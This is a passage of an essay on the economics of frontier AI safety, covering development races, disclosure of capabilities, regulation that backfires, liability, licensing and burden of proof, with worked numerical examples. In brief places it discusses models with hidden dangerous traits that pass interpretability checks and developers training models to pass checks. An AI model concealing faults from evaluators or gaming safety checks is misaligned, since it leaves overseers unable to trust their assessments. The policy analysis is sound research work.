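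A has a capability of 1.4, B has 1.0, and both know this. A's best choice is a system that is 50% safe, which leaves it a performance of 0.9. To overtake A, B would have to make its own system less than 10% safe, so it would expect less than 0.1 from winning. B doesn't try, because it can expect 0.1 from losing (50% of 0.2). But if A made its system any safer, B would gain by making its own system less safe to overtake A. The table shows how A's choice depends on its lead.

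| A's lead in capability | Safety of A's system | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

An inspection could therefore make the race much safer if it revealed a large gap between A and B, or much more dangerous if it revealed that they were almost level. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the average risk is usually lower when capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own. The exception is a race in which a small lead almost guarantees victory. In their main example, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

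Secrecy has dangers too. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace.

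For interpretability, this suggests treating safety findings and capability findings differently. An auditor could publish a model's faults and how often its own checks miss such faults, but report newly discovered abilities only to a regulator. The benefit may be small, since rivals can already judge roughly where they stand from the benchmark scores companies publish.

A government could also try to help the more careful developer win. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled subsidies for computing power. In their model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. But subsidising a developer only slightly more careful than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely.

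### How a weak safety rule can backfire

For many AI products, one company makes a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as predicting sepsis. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies.

In the simplest version of their model, the maker first raises the product's safety, and the adapter then raises it further. Safer products earn more money, which the two companies share. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and the cost is the square of that amount, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. The table assumes that a product with a safety level of 1 earns 1 and that the companies split the revenue equally.

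| Rule | Safety added by maker | Safety added by adapter | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Adapter must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Adapter must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Maker must reach 0.5, adapter 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. A rule that requires the adapter to reach 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level. The maker knows that the adapter must reach 0.4 even if the maker does no safety work, so the maker stops doing any, and the adapter does just enough to comply.

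Requiring the maker to keep its safety work at the original 0.25 would prevent this. Stronger rules on both companies work better, doubling the product's safety and raising both companies' profits. Without rules, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the extra revenue, so both do too little. Both would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so, which is why a rule on both helps. A strong rule on the adapter alone also doubles safety, but it leaves the adapter with no profit and so little reason to stay in business.

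This is crowding out, because the maker does less checking and nobody uses the product more boldly. It could easily happen with interpretability. If a regulator required only hospital software vendors to inspect their products, the company that built the underlying model might leave inspection to them. The vendors might find fewer problems than the company would, because they may not have access to the model's training data or internal workings.

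The model assumes that customers pay more for safer products and that companies always obey the rules. If customers can't tell how safe a product is, its maker may do little safety work even without a rule, so a weak rule would crowd out less of it.

### Which measures could preserve a safety gain?

Interpretability can lead to more deployment by making a model safer, by making people overestimate its safety, or by satisfying a gatekeeper without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. The table shows which of these each measure could stop.

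| Measure | More use after a real safety gain | More use after an overestimated gain | Approval on weak evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use fixed before the check | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | People wait for a model that may be safe |
| Licences | Stops it if society would lose | Stops it if the regulator spots the error | Depends on the regulator's standards | Delay, and fewer competitors |
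| Outside auditors | No effect | Make it less likely | Make it less likely | Fees and access to company secrets |
| Published sensitivity figures | No effect | Make it less likely | Make it less likely | Large tests with planted faults |
| Liability | Discourages it if others could be harmed | Gives companies a reason to check | Little effect | Slow and uncertain court cases |
| Staged use with a power to withdraw | Slows it | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Keeping a fallback ready |
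| Making systems already in use safer | Leaves little room for it | No effect | No effect | Less work on future systems |

Limits fixed in advance are the most reliable measure but also the bluntest. AI companies' own safety policies, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls "if-then commitments", are similar, but they usually let a developer expand as much as it likes once the required protections are ready.

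A commitment could also limit how much use grows. For example, a hospital group could commit to increasing a model's use by at most 25% whenever a check appears to halve the model's failure rate. If the estimate is right, harm falls by 37.5% and the offset fraction is 0.25. If the failure rate actually fell by only 10%, harm rises by 12.5%, compared with 80% if the group had doubled the model's use.

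These limits would also have to cover a developer's own use of its models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so.

Guest and colleagues recommend licences as one answer to the dangerous valley, because a government that profits less from a release has less reason to accept a risk to the public. They also want fewer companies to be able to release a dangerous system on their own. In the earlier example, where each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a system safe, the chance of at least one release was 41% with five developers. With two, it is 19%. But Guest and colleagues warn that restricting who can build powerful AI could concentrate power in the companies that remain. A licence also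 makes a clean result more valuable, which gives vendors more reason to seek an easy check.

Outside auditors have less reason than the developer to conclude that a system is safe, although the rating agencies show that being a separate company isn't enough. Published sensitivity figures would help buyers judge the auditors, but a developer that knew which faults a check missed could train its models to pass it. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) suggests telling decision-makers about risks they have underestimated. This is unlikely to cause risk compensation, since it makes a system seem more dangerous.

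Liability makes the developer bear more of the harm. In the earlier valley example, a developer that stood to gain 10 or lose 100 released its system once the chance of disaster fell below 10%, though the release benefited society only if the chance was below 0.2%. If courts could make the developer lose 1,000, it would wait until the chance fell below 1%. For its threshold to match society's, it would have to lose 5,000, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

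Guest and colleagues mention another approach, the Windfall Clause, under which developers would give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. If a developer could keep only 1 of its gain of 10, it would also wait until the chance of disaster was below 1%. The clause could work even where the damage would be too large for any company to pay, but it would weaken the incentive to build useful systems.

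Staged use helps most with faults that appear fairly often. A model that fails badly once in 1,000 uses has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in its first 3,000, so staff could notice the problem before the model spreads. If it fails once in 100,000 uses, the chance is 3%. Guest and colleagues suggest that developers keep the ability to restrict or withdraw a model later by running it on their own servers and giving customers access over the internet. Customers would then depend more on the developer and couldn't run the model privately.

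Trammell also recommends improving systems that companies would have deployed anyway, rather than more powerful ones they are holding back because of the danger. Stafford and colleagues similarly suggest making weaker technologies safer so that states choose them over powerful ones. But many people may already be working on systems close to release, so an extra researcher might add more by preparing for later ones.

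Stafford and colleagues add that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh any extra risk-taking. In their example with less hostile states, cutting the risk per use from 22% to 16% did harm, and even a cut to about 5% would have left the race slightly more dangerous than before. But Guest and colleagues note that withholding results makes it harder for other scientists to check and build on them. Withholding interpretability results could mean that nobody notices a tool's faults until companies depend on it.

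### Who has to prove that a model is safe?

The effect of a clean result also depends on who has the burden of proof. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 875 got a clean result, and 20 of those (2.3%) had a dangerous hidden trait. The check flagged the other 125, and 80 of those had the trait.

Suppose the developer must show that its model has less than a 1% chance of having the trait. A clean result isn't enough, because 20 of the 875 models that pass the check, or about 2.3%, have the trait. The developer therefore can't sell any of these models without more evidence. Now suppose instead that the government must show that a model probably has the trait before blocking its sale. It can block the 125 flagged models, since 64% of them have the trait, but the other 875 go on sale, including the 20 faulty ones. Under this second rule, if nobody has to run the check, the government has no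 grounds to block any model, and all 100 faulty ones go on sale.

When the government has the burden of proof, the developer can sell a model without a clean result, but when the developer has the burden, a clean result can allow a sale that would otherwise be blocked. Overrating the check therefore matters much more in the second case. If the developer persuades the regulator that the check catches 99% of faulty models, the estimated risk after a clean result is only 0.12%, and the same 875 models go on sale, including the same 20 faulty ones. A strict rule therefore helps only if the sensitivity figure is reliable.

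The EU's AI Act puts much of the burden on developers. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) explains that makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout development and use. The Act also has rules for organisations that use high-risk systems, so it covers both ends of the chain in Laufer and colleagues' model, although that doesn't guarantee the rules are strong enough. Ziosi and colleagues write that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should give their reasons for releasing a model and leave a safety margin for errors in their tests. Developers often leave out this margin.

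A safety margin could prevent some of the harm from overrated checks. If the limit is 1% and past estimates have been up to four times too low, the regulator could require an estimate below 0.25%. That margin wouldn't be enough in the example above, where the estimate was about twenty times too low.

Companies also largely choose their own risk limits. Singhal objects that this leaves the developer to decide which risks are tolerable. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with US aviation, where the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A developer with a lenient limit can meet its burden of proof with a weak check.

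A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). A clean result would then be useful mainly as a defence in court. That defence could be strong, because a hidden fault that appears only in rare situations may not look like an imminent risk until it causes harm. The bill wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence, so a developer might be able to choose an undemanding evaluator. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a part that would override some state laws.

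The current US arrangement is harder to classify. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, from October 2026, treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

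The government has shown that it can stop or delay a release, which could limit the harm if interpretability tests miss a problem. But in November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to share information about the framework. Outsiders can't tell what a developer has to prove, or whether a clean interpretability result would help prove it.
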